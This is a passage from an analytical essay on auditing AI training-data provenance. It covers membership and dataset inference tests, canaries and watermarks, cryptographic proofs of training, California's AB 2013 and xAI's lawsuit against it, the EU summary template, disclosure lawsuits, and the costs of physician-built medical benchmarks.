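| 500 | 6% | 1% | 30 | 95 | 24% |

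The last row is closer to what Hayes and colleagues achieved. If the scores of used and unused texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 finds only about 6% of used texts when it wrongly flags 1% of unused ones.

These calculations also assume a known false-alarm rate. Measuring it for particular works would require a version of the model trained without them, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. Jie Zhang and colleagues therefore argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership tests are unsound as proof. This is a strong objection to using such a test alone in a lawsuit, but an auditor could still use one to decide which sources to ask about.

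### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about single texts can be combined to test a whole dataset. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes a dataset test that compares the suspect texts with similar texts that were certainly not in the model's training data. The tester computes several membership scores for every text and uses part of each set to learn how best to combine them. A statistical test on the remaining texts then shows whether the combined scores point to membership more strongly for the suspect texts than for the comparison texts.

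Suppose training shifts the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect in one post. With 1,000 texts in each set, the standard error of the difference is √(2/1000), or about 0.045 standard deviations. The shift is then 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

But a large sample also makes any other difference between the two sets statistically significant. If the forum's unseen posts are newer or shorter than the suspect ones, the test may wrongly indicate that a developer trained on the suspect posts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found a difference even when a single author's blog posts were randomly split into training and held-out sets. An owner could also cheat by deliberately choosing an unsuitable comparison set.

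Few owners have kept suitable unpublished text. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* proposes generating such text with a small model trained on the owner's work, though the generation process may itself introduce differences from the original.

Another problem is that many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities behind their outputs. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces CatShift, a test that needs only the output text. The tester fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, measures how much its completions change, and compares this with the change for unseen data. The test still needs a comparison set, and it works only if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

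### Fingerprints of a dataset

Two methods from 2026 look for a dataset's characteristic style or associations instead of its exact wording. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Distribution Provenance Audit (DPA), which is for a dataset owner who can only send queries to a fine-tuned model. The owner starts with blank or neutral prompts, such as "however", to avoid steering the model towards the owner's subject. The software varies the model's answers to make new prompts until it has about 2,000 outputs, then compares these with 2,000 of the owner's texts.

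The comparison divides a score for similarity of meaning by a penalty for differences in vocabulary. In one test on a medical model, the meaning scores were 0.785 for the real training data and 0.758 for unrelated medical flashcards. The penalties were 1.003 and 1.845, so the final scores were 0.78 and 0.41. DPA reports that the model used the owner's data only if the score is above 0.5 with 95% confidence.

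Huang and colleagues tried DPA on three models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on medical or legal text. On average, DPA detected 95.62% of the models that had used the owner's data and wrongly flagged 4.38% of the others. It also worked when the trainer had paraphrased the data or passed on its content through a second model, while a standard membership test failed in these cases. But Huang and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same few datasets they reported results on, so the error rates on new data could be higher.

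Even with these rates, an owner who screened 10,000 fine-tuned models, 500 of them trained on the data, would get 478 correct flags and 416 false ones. The method also can't show which documents a model learned from. It flagged models even when the owner's sample had no documents in common with the training data, because the sample came from the same source. This helps an owner who doesn't know which part of a collection a trainer took. However, the most distinctive words in the collection of Delaware court rulings included "Delaware", so a model fine-tuned on other Delaware rulings might well be flagged too.

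The other method requires access to the model's internals and is for models that sort text into categories, such as emotions. The tester measures how strongly the model associates each of several thousand keywords with each category. The tester then trains a reference model on the suspect dataset alone, measures its associations in the same way, and checks how closely the two sets match. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) tested this method on models with 14 million parameters.

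The method had an AUC of 0.980 on a group of emotion datasets. On texts by non-native English speakers, it did slightly worse than the best older test, probably because those datasets had fewer keywords in common. It beat the older tests by more than 60% on medical abstracts, but Gobeajă and colleagues had divided the abstracts by topic, which favours a method based on keywords. They report AUC rather than error rates at a fixed threshold, so an auditor can't tell how many false accusations to expect. They also warn that a dataset very similar to the real one may score just as highly.

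Neither experiment shows that an outsider could find one forum among the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a chatbot. The two experiments are more relevant to a company that suspects a competitor of fine-tuning a small model on the company's customer records.

### Planted markers

Owners can avoid having to find a comparison set by planting a random marker in their text before they publish it. Suppose the forum's operator generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and adds it to many pages. If the published string is later more predictable to a model than all the other 999, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. This false-alarm rate is known because the operator chose the string at random. Shen and colleagues call markers "indisputable" evidence of use, and Jie Zhang and colleagues also accept them as a sound form of proof.

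*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) recommends such markers, often called canaries, particularly for dangerous data. It also recommends requiring the largest developers to disclose their datasets to a third-party evaluator.

A developer can filter out strings that look random, and deleting duplicates may leave too few copies for the model to learn. Watermarks are harder to spot because they change ordinary words. *LexiMark* (2025), for example, replaces some of a text's words with others. In one test, on a model trained on only 35% of the watermarked records, 50 watermarked records and 50 records known to be unused were enough for a p-value below 0.05. But at that threshold one innocent developer in 20 would fail the test, so an owner who tests many models needs a much stricter threshold.

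Huang and colleagues write that paraphrasing defeats dataset watermarks. Watermarking by word substitution would also be risky for the nurse, since it could change the meaning of a drug warning. It is too late to watermark a post from 2015 that crawlers have already copied.

### Text a model can recite

The most striking evidence that a model was trained on a text is a long passage that it reproduces word for word. Testers usually give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it continues with the exact original. A correct continuation of a long, unusual text is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but that most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books.

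Failure to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that their membership test had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The nurse's post, which may have appeared only once or twice in the data, would probably be just as hard to extract.

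A model that can complete a passage word for word may not have been trained on an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete from the first. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages.

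Liu and colleagues found that the filter had missed near-copies of the passages they examined. When they also removed any text that had five consecutive tokens in common with a passage, the share fell to about 1%. The remainder was mostly predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively reinventing a passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on another model, found that many memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. A model that recites a standard licence could have learned it from any of thousands of projects.

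Liu and colleagues then showed that a developer could exploit this. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions they replaced every second token with a random one, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters, which changes the tokens. After brief fine-tuning on the damaged versions, even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce one of the originals. Yet searching the training data for any few consecutive tokens from that original would have found nothing.

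These results make it unclear what "in the training data" means. Developers usually count a text as a member of the training data if the two share a sequence of n tokens. As in searches for leaked test questions, a large n misses reworded copies, while a small n counts texts that share only stock phrases with the data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" for similar reasons.

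A developer could therefore truthfully answer "no" to a membership query about a text that its model can recite. The answer is informative only if the developer also explains what it counts as a match. Shen and colleagues point out that people who inspect training data under a court order face the same problem if they search only for exact wording.

### Checks from inside the company

The developer can make its statements easier to check by committing to a dataset before training starts. It computes a hash of every document, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes. It can't replace a document later without changing the published hash. To prove that a document is in a dataset of a billion documents, it has to reveal only about 30 hashes. If it sorted the documents' hashes first, it can also prove that a document is absent by revealing the two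 adjacent hashes that the missing document's hash would fall between.

Such a proof covers only exact copies. It also doesn't show that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. The developer needs a proof of training to show that.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data in it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such a proof can cover every step of training: the model's predictions, the gradients and the change to the parameters. If the proof runs from the random starting parameters to the finished model, the developer can't have added undisclosed data. This is the only method discussed here that could show that a statement about training data left nothing out, at least for one model.

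The problem is how long the proofs take to produce. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for language models with up to 13 billion parameters by timing individual operations on artificial inputs and adding up the results, rather than by proving a complete training run.

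*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* suggests starting with fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of a model. A developer could then prove that it had fine-tuned the model only on the doctor's questions. But the proof would not cover the data used for pretraining, which is where the nurse's post would be. Another kind of proof takes less computation because the amount needed doesn't grow with the number of training steps. It certifies that a model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs an auditor chose, but it doesn't show what data the developer used.

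Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses spot checks instead of cryptography. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. An auditor repeats a few stretches of training and compares the results with the saved copies. They never match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer can exploit.

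In *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think* (2023), Congyu Fang and colleagues described ways to forge these records with little computation. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. Liu and colleagues cite related work on how a developer might refute a membership test by replacing the disputed text in its records with other texts that would have changed the parameters in almost the same way.

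Secure hardware requires much less computation than a cryptographic proof because the chip does the training calculations only once. The developer loads encrypted data into a protected part of the processor, which decrypts it and runs the training program. The chip then signs a statement that identifies the program, and the program can include the dataset's hash in its output. An auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the program doesn't accept any other data.

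The auditor also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the chip, which is difficult when the developer owns it. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from secure Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer with such a key could sign false statements about its own training. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it would be harder if an independent company ran the data centre.

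### What no test of a model can show

Suppose two companies train models on the same text, with the same program and random choices. One company got permission from every author and paid them, while the other copied everything without asking. The two models have identical parameters, so testing the models cannot reveal which company had permission.

The same is true of every other fact about how a developer got its data. No one can tell from a model whether a book came from a shop or a pirate site, what a forum's terms were in 2015, or how much a company paid the people who labelled its data. Shen and colleagues also conclude that querying a model can't show whether anyone consented. A planted marker can prove that the forum's text reached the model, but not whether the forum sold it.

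Checks from inside have the same limit. If a dataset has a field marked "author consented", a cryptographic proof can show that the field was there when training began, but not that the author had agreed. To establish that, an auditor has to read the contract and confirm it with the person who supposedly agreed. An auditor can easily do this for the doctor, whose name the evaluation company has on file, but usually can't for the nurse, because the developer has at most a username.

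## Will developers disclose their sources?

Outsiders can check a statement about training data only if it is specific, and "we used publicly available data" is too vague to check. The argument that evaluation can repair data records therefore also depends on its fourth premise, that developers will disclose their data despite secrecy and legal risk. California and the EU now require some disclosure, and lawsuits have forced developers to reveal more.

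Most developers voluntarily disclose little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they publish about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the criteria and the group of companies had changed, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Training data was one of the subjects they disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that secrecy is largely a choice, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which worry about legal risk, and its models don't compete directly with the leading chatbots.

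### California's twelve topics

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), known as AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It covers generative AI that Californians can use, whether free or paid, including models released since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, addressing at least these topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
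2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information, which describes groups without identifying anyone
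9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law's first and sixth topics are the closest to provenance. No topic covers what authors agreed to or whether anyone credited them, and the "owner" of a dataset of forum posts could be the forum itself. The law was meant for customers, and *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data AI products had learned from.

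The first drafts demanded more. That analysis describes the bill as it stood in April 2024, and Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) describes the June version:

| | April 2024 | June 2024 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI in general | AI in general | Generative AI |
| Form | A description of each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets | A high-level summary of the datasets |
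| Number of data points | A figure, estimated if the dataset keeps changing | A general range is enough | A general range is enough |
| Contents | A definition of each category, with sample values | A definition of each category, with sample values | A description of the types of data |
| Cleaning | A description | A description | Whether there was any, and its purpose |
| Dates of use | First and last | First and last | First |

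The change from "each dataset" to "the datasets" probably mattered most, because it let a developer describe all its training data in a few general sentences. Under the April wording, a developer that had trained on the nurse's forum might have had to list the forum's archive separately and show what an entry looked like.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that disclosure could reveal business strategies even when a developer marked its datasets as protected. A coalition that included the trade association TechNet wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems. Shen and colleagues, who traced the bill's history, conclude that legislators made the requirements vaguer as they tried to reconcile transparency with these concerns.

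Enforcement is weak too. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. It would most likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation. Writers could also sue under that law, but they would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose, and they could not collect the penalty. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance or acted against any developer, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). The newsletter Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

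### What four developers posted

The law sets no standard format, so the summaries differ in length and detail:

| Developer | Sources described | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and paid trainers, synthetic data | Collection began around 2018; users can opt out of training |
| Google | One brief statement for all its generative services, from advertising to Gemini | Datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information |
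| Anthropic | The most detailed of the three that Shen and colleagues compared, with an attempt to cover every required topic | Some details of how it acquires and processes data |
| xAI | Broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material | Posted the day after it sued to block the law |

Google is unusually frank about copyright but gives little detail. It says it uses protected material "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". This covers both publishers that signed contracts and bloggers whom nobody asked for permission, and readers can't tell how much of the data comes from each.

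Shen and colleagues compared three summaries and found none specific enough to protect copyright or personal data, or to change how developers train. The nurse's post would fall under "publicly available data" in OpenAI's summary or "public internet data" in xAI's, along with most of the web. If the forum had sold its archive, the post would fall under "data from partners", and the nurse still wouldn't know which partner. Popular AI describes the summaries as slightly more useful, because a named source and a collection period can at least give an illustrator somewhere to start looking.

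### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

The trade-secret argument has some force. xAI wrote in its complaint that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Shen and colleagues, who favour more transparency, note that outsiders know little about which data gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 its skill in mathematics and programming. A competitor with that information could avoid many experiments. xAI later argued that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what to collect. AB 2013 has no explicit exemption for trade secrets, as Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes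 Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* points out, though it doesn't override the protection they already have under California law.

On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law for xAI while the case continued (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI's arguments were mostly about the AI industry in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal was also not persuaded that the word "dataset" was too vague, since xAI had used it throughout its own complaint.

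The free-speech claim was harder to dismiss, and it depends on how strictly a court examines the law. xAI wants "strict scrutiny", under which California would need a compelling reason and a rule tightly fitted to it. Bernal applied an intermediate test for commercial speech, which requires a substantial public interest and a rule no broader than necessary. California and its supporters prefer an easier test that courts have used for factual, uncontroversial disclosures about products.

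Bernal's reasoning resembles Vincent's. In an extract quoted in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the judge suggested that a customer might want to know whether a model had learned from medical data before relying on it. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But the judge also thought later evidence might show that high-level summaries have little value to consumers, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim. A summary that lists only "public internet data" might well be of little use to a hospital.

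xAI seized on this doubt in its appeal. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that California had offered no justification except "consumer curiosity", which is not enough, and that Bernal had merely speculated that the state might find a better one. California replied that facts which help people choose between products are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

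Several groups filed briefs supporting California. Columbia University's Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argued for relaxed review and saw no sign that the law placed an undue burden on xAI's speech. A group of AI researchers warned that undisclosed training data can hide "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Vincent's argument depends on this link between evaluation and disclosure. But evaluators need to know which test questions were in the data, and none of the twelve topics covers that.

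The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. The law's list of topics is open-ended, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision. It is considering only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, and developers still have to post summaries until it rules.

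If xAI wins a broad ruling on free-speech grounds, it could endanger other laws that require developers to disclose safety information, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to those laws. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for one of the groups supporting California, expects the state to win but worries that repeated requests to suspend such laws would make them unreliable.

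California might also win in a way that makes AB 2013 nearly useless to contributors. Sokhansanj observes that if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to argue that compliance reveals anything valuable. The state's lawyers have moved toward this position by stressing that the law requires only high-level descriptions.

### The EU's common form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template so that every developer has to answer the same questions. Developers of new models have had to publish summaries since August 2025, and those with models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,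 whichever is higher.

The template has sections on the model and the rough size of its training data, the sources of that data, and how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. The most specific questions are about web crawling. A developer has to name its crawlers, say when they collected data, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies may list fewer.

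If a crawl covered 15 million domains, the list would have 1.5 million names. A large medical forum would probably be among them, and the nurse could look it up, but a small forum might be missing. The list would be much more useful than any of the Californian summaries, although it would not show whether the crawler had copied a particular post.

The template requires much less detail about licensed data, even though this data is the best documented. A developer has to state whether it has licensing agreements with rights holders and what kinds of content they cover, but doesn't have to name the rights holders. If a developer scraped the nurse's forum, the forum might appear in the summary, but it wouldn't have to if the forum had sold the developer its archive. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their contracts confidential, but the nurse has at least as much reason to want to know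 about a sale as about scraping, because somebody made money from it.

Kochetkov calls this summary the only routine source of information for rights holders who want to know whether a developer respected their opt-outs. It serves that purpose poorly because the rules are designed to help regulators supervise developers, not to answer individual authors' questions.

### Why a published summary may change little

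Shen and colleagues distinguish three ways data transparency laws fall short. They look to food labels for evidence because campaigners often call for "nutrition facts" for AI.

The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. For example, AB 2013's supporters hoped it would help with copyright. But copyright protects almost any original text as soon as it is written, so nearly every developer that uses web data should answer yes to the law's question about protected material. That answer doesn't tell an author whether a particular work was used. Finding out takes membership access, the ability to check whether the training data includes a given work, which no law requires developers to provide.

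The same gap affects disclosures about bias. A hospital might read a summary to find out whether a model had learned from a representative group of patients. However, a developer can compensate for unrepresentative data by giving some records more weight in training, or skew representative data in the same way. The summary would describe the data but not how the developer had weighted it.

The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. Specialist agencies enforce US food law, while AB 2013 has no such agency. Yet the food agencies gave up random sampling even after finding large errors in vitamin labels. From 1998 to 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. American consumers cannot sue over a label under federal law, although competitors can. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed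 the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate and blueberry juice, though a jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

Competitors could try to police each other's data summaries in the same way. They have the technical expertise that state officials lack, but a developer with a similar history of scraping would have little reason to challenge a rival's summary.

Even accurate, well-enforced disclosures may not change what companies do, a problem Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". When the United States began requiring food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because declaring sesame was less risky for companies than omitting it from the label. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from. Google's admission that its datasets may include copyrighted material is similar, because a developer can protect itself by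 adding such a sentence to every summary without changing its data.

Customers who object also need another model to switch to, and they won't have one if every model that writes well about the news has learned from newspapers without permission. Most people won't read long disclosures either. US home loans can involve some 50 disclosure forms, which have done little to stop predatory lending. Shen and colleagues would therefore write disclosures for journalists, researchers and non-profits, who could compare developers and explain the results to everyone else. This seems right, and the EU's long lists of domains suit such readers better than California's short statements do, since one journalist with a search tool could tell a million site owners that they are on a list.

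### Honest answers and lawsuits

The hardest problem is that a specific disclosure can be used as evidence against the developer. If a US court rejects a fair-use defence, the owner of a work registered in time can choose statutory damages of at least $750 per work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. A developer that listed 1,000 such books would risk at least $750,000. If it left them out, it would risk a $2,500 penalty under California's disclosure law, or a multiple of that if a court counted several violations, and only if the state discovered the omission.

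Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. It can do so without lying, by writing a summary so general that nobody could prove it false.

Some companies may have gone further and avoided keeping records. The Senate committee's analysis quotes a 2023 finding by Kevin Schaul and colleagues that many companies did not document their training data, "even internally", for fear of discovering personal information or copyrighted material. If that is still true, a disclosure law can't make developers publish records they never kept. They could reconstruct some of them, but they would be paying to produce evidence that their opponents could use against them.

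Other pressures, including the *Bartz* ruling on fair use, favour better records. AB 2013 may also lead companies to investigate their data even if they publish little about it. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, urges companies to audit the provenance of their training data. Companies that follow this advice will know more about their sources, but they can keep the results private.

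Legislators could reduce the conflict by raising the penalty for silence or by limiting how claimants can use an honest disclosure in court. They could also let developers give a regulator the details in confidence. SB 53, for instance, allows developers to remove trade secrets from what they publish. Confidential disclosure would help a regulator catch a false summary, but the nurse would learn nothing from it.

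### What lawsuits have produced

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors obtained access to the training data itself, which no disclosure law provides. Under a 2024 court order, OpenAI let the authors' lawyers and experts inspect data at its offices on a secured computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but copy very little.

Such searches are slow and depend on the developer's cooperation. In its own case against OpenAI, the *New York Times* reported in November 2024 that its experts and lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching training data on machines that OpenAI provided. OpenAI's engineers then erased some of the search results, apparently by accident, and the searchers had to redo part of the work. Confidentiality rules also bind the people who inspect the data, much as they bind auditors.

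The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* produced a list of 482,460 works that anyone can search by title. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees and costs, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. Judge William Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval that month. By comparison, California's maximum penalty for a disclosure violation is $2,500.

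The list is still far from a record of Anthropic's training data. It shows that Anthropic downloaded a book from one of two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, but not that Anthropic trained any model on it. It leaves out web pages, the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, and most of the pirated files. Alsup had found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but many were duplicates or did not meet the settlement's conditions, which included a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration.

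Lawyers could compile the list partly because the pirate libraries had catalogued their books. Alsup declined to let authors sue as a group over a third collection, Books3, whose files were much harder to match to particular works and owners. The quality of provenance records therefore affected which authors could join the case.

Kochetkov describes US rules on AI training as precise but fragmentary, and available only after litigation. The same is true of the facts that litigation uncovers. Half a million books now appear on a public list because their owners had registered them, lawyers thought the claims worth pursuing, and the judge found a serious legal fault in how Anthropic got them. A billion-dollar case over forum posts is unlikely, so their use probably won't be disclosed this way.

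### Answers on request

Some legislators want authors to be able to get this information without a full lawsuit. The TRAIN Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would let copyright owners ask a court clerk for a subpoena if they believe in good faith that a developer used their work. The developer would have to hand over records identifying the works it used. If it refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work, so developers would have much less to gain from keeping no records.

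In the United Kingdom, the House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they use, and the House of Commons rejected the proposal each time. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as passed, only required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, with the report to include proposals on disclosure by developers.

California's AB 412, which the state Assembly passed in 2025, was another attempt to require disclosure. A 2025 version of the bill required developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data and to answer copyright owners who asked about their own works.

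The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that developers could not meet such a requirement. Copyright does not depend on registration, so developers have no complete list of protected works to check their data against. A web page may contain text by one person, a photograph by another and a long quotation from a third, and their rights may have passed to publishers or heirs. The foundation also warned that only the largest companies could afford to comply, putting start-ups at a disadvantage.

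This is a convincing objection to requiring a complete list of works and owners. Supporters of AB 412 can reply that developers don't need such a list if owners identify their own works. Under the 2025 version, an owner would supply a copyright registration number and a digital fingerprint of the work, and the developer would search its data for a match. A large company could do this with the tools it uses to look for leaked test questions. A start-up that had built on someone else's model and never had the original data would find it harder.

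Answering requests would also reveal less to competitors than publishing a list of sources. A rival could still learn a good deal by submitting thousands of web pages and noting which ones matched, unless every request had to come from the work's registered owner. That rule would make asking harder for people who never thought of their writing as property. The nurse would have to register a forum post from 2015 with the US Copyright Office, and pay the fee, before asking whether a model had been trained on it.

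## Would better records help the people whose work is used?

Even if a developer confirmed that it had used the nurse's post, the nurse might gain nothing. The argument's fifth premise is that records give contributors more credit, control or pay. Scraped data is a poor test of this because few such records exist. Paid expert evaluation is a better test because the companies that organise it know who did the work, what qualifications they have and how long they took.

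### How doctors built HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test's 5,000 conversations came partly from software and partly from people trying to make models fail. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers, about ten per conversation, and a model grades the answers against them.

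An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible. For the earlier question about warfarin and ciprofloxacin, the criteria might give 10 points for naming the right blood test, 5 for warning about bleeding, and −8 for telling the patient to stop warfarin without asking a doctor. An answer that names the test but gives the bad advice gets 2 points out of 15, or 13%. Another doctor might have chosen different criteria or points, so a hospital has good reason to ask who chose these.

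The successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), came out in April 2026 and used conversations that physicians had written themselves with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. OpenMFM's teaching summary, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), reports that 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed and that OpenAI chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. One physician held each conversation and wrote the criteria, another reviewed them independently, and a final review settled any ambiguities.

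OpenAI also had specialists answer every task without AI but with web access and unlimited time. They scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The article notes that OpenAI built the test on which its own model came first. The company also deliberately included more of the conversations that were difficult for its recent models. A hospital would need this information to interpret either score.

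However, the hospital needs to know the doctors' qualifications and the procedures they followed, not their names. An evaluator could keep every contributor anonymous and still produce a trustworthy test. Whether to credit contributors is therefore a separate decision, and projects have made different choices.

OpenAI named physicians in its HealthBench report. Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* lists 13 of them with their hospitals, but not which criteria each one wrote. HealthBench Professional has 16 authors, so at least 174 of its 190 physicians are not authors. A smaller project, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), thanks 19 clinicians by name for writing criteria to judge software that documents medical visits. Five clinicians who helped validate the criteria also contributed to the paper. Canvas Medical, which makes the software,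 paid for the clinicians' work.

Developers also use such judgments to improve models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses, and that their feedback becomes criteria for measuring and improving later ones. *ClinAlign* (2026) trains medical models on criteria for 7,034 questions. Software drafted these criteria and physicians revised them. In another version, software wrote the criteria from a set of general health principles, which made it easier to add more questions. Vincent guessed that the tests of 2026 would become the training data of 2027, but material of this kind is already used for training.

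### What drives the $30 million estimate

Vincent's estimate for one round of medical evaluation multiplies five numbers:

30 specialties × 1,000 cases × 10 reviews × ½ hour × $200 = $30 million

Halving any one of them halves the total, so the estimate is only as good as its weakest assumption. Each row here changes one assumption and keeps the others:

| Change | Physician hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
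| None | 150,000 | $30 million |
| $400 an hour | 150,000 | $60 million |
| Three reviews per case | 45,000 | $9 million |
| Five minutes per review | 25,000 | $5 million |
| 100 cases per specialty | 15,000 | $3 million |

The hourly rate is plausible. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms recruit professionals at $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*.

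Half an hour per review looks too long. If OpenAI's network of about 260 physicians did all 700,000 reviews, each physician averaged about 2,700. At half an hour each, that would take 1,350 hours, or most of a working year, and the physicians presumably also had patients to see. Many of the reviews were probably much shorter. A careful review of a difficult case might take half an hour, but a developer can advertise a large number of reviews without paying for that much care.

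Ten reviews per case may also be more than a buyer needs. If C is the variance between cases, R is the variance between doctors judging the same case, n is the number of cases and m is the number of reviews per case, the variance of the average score is

(C + R/m) / n

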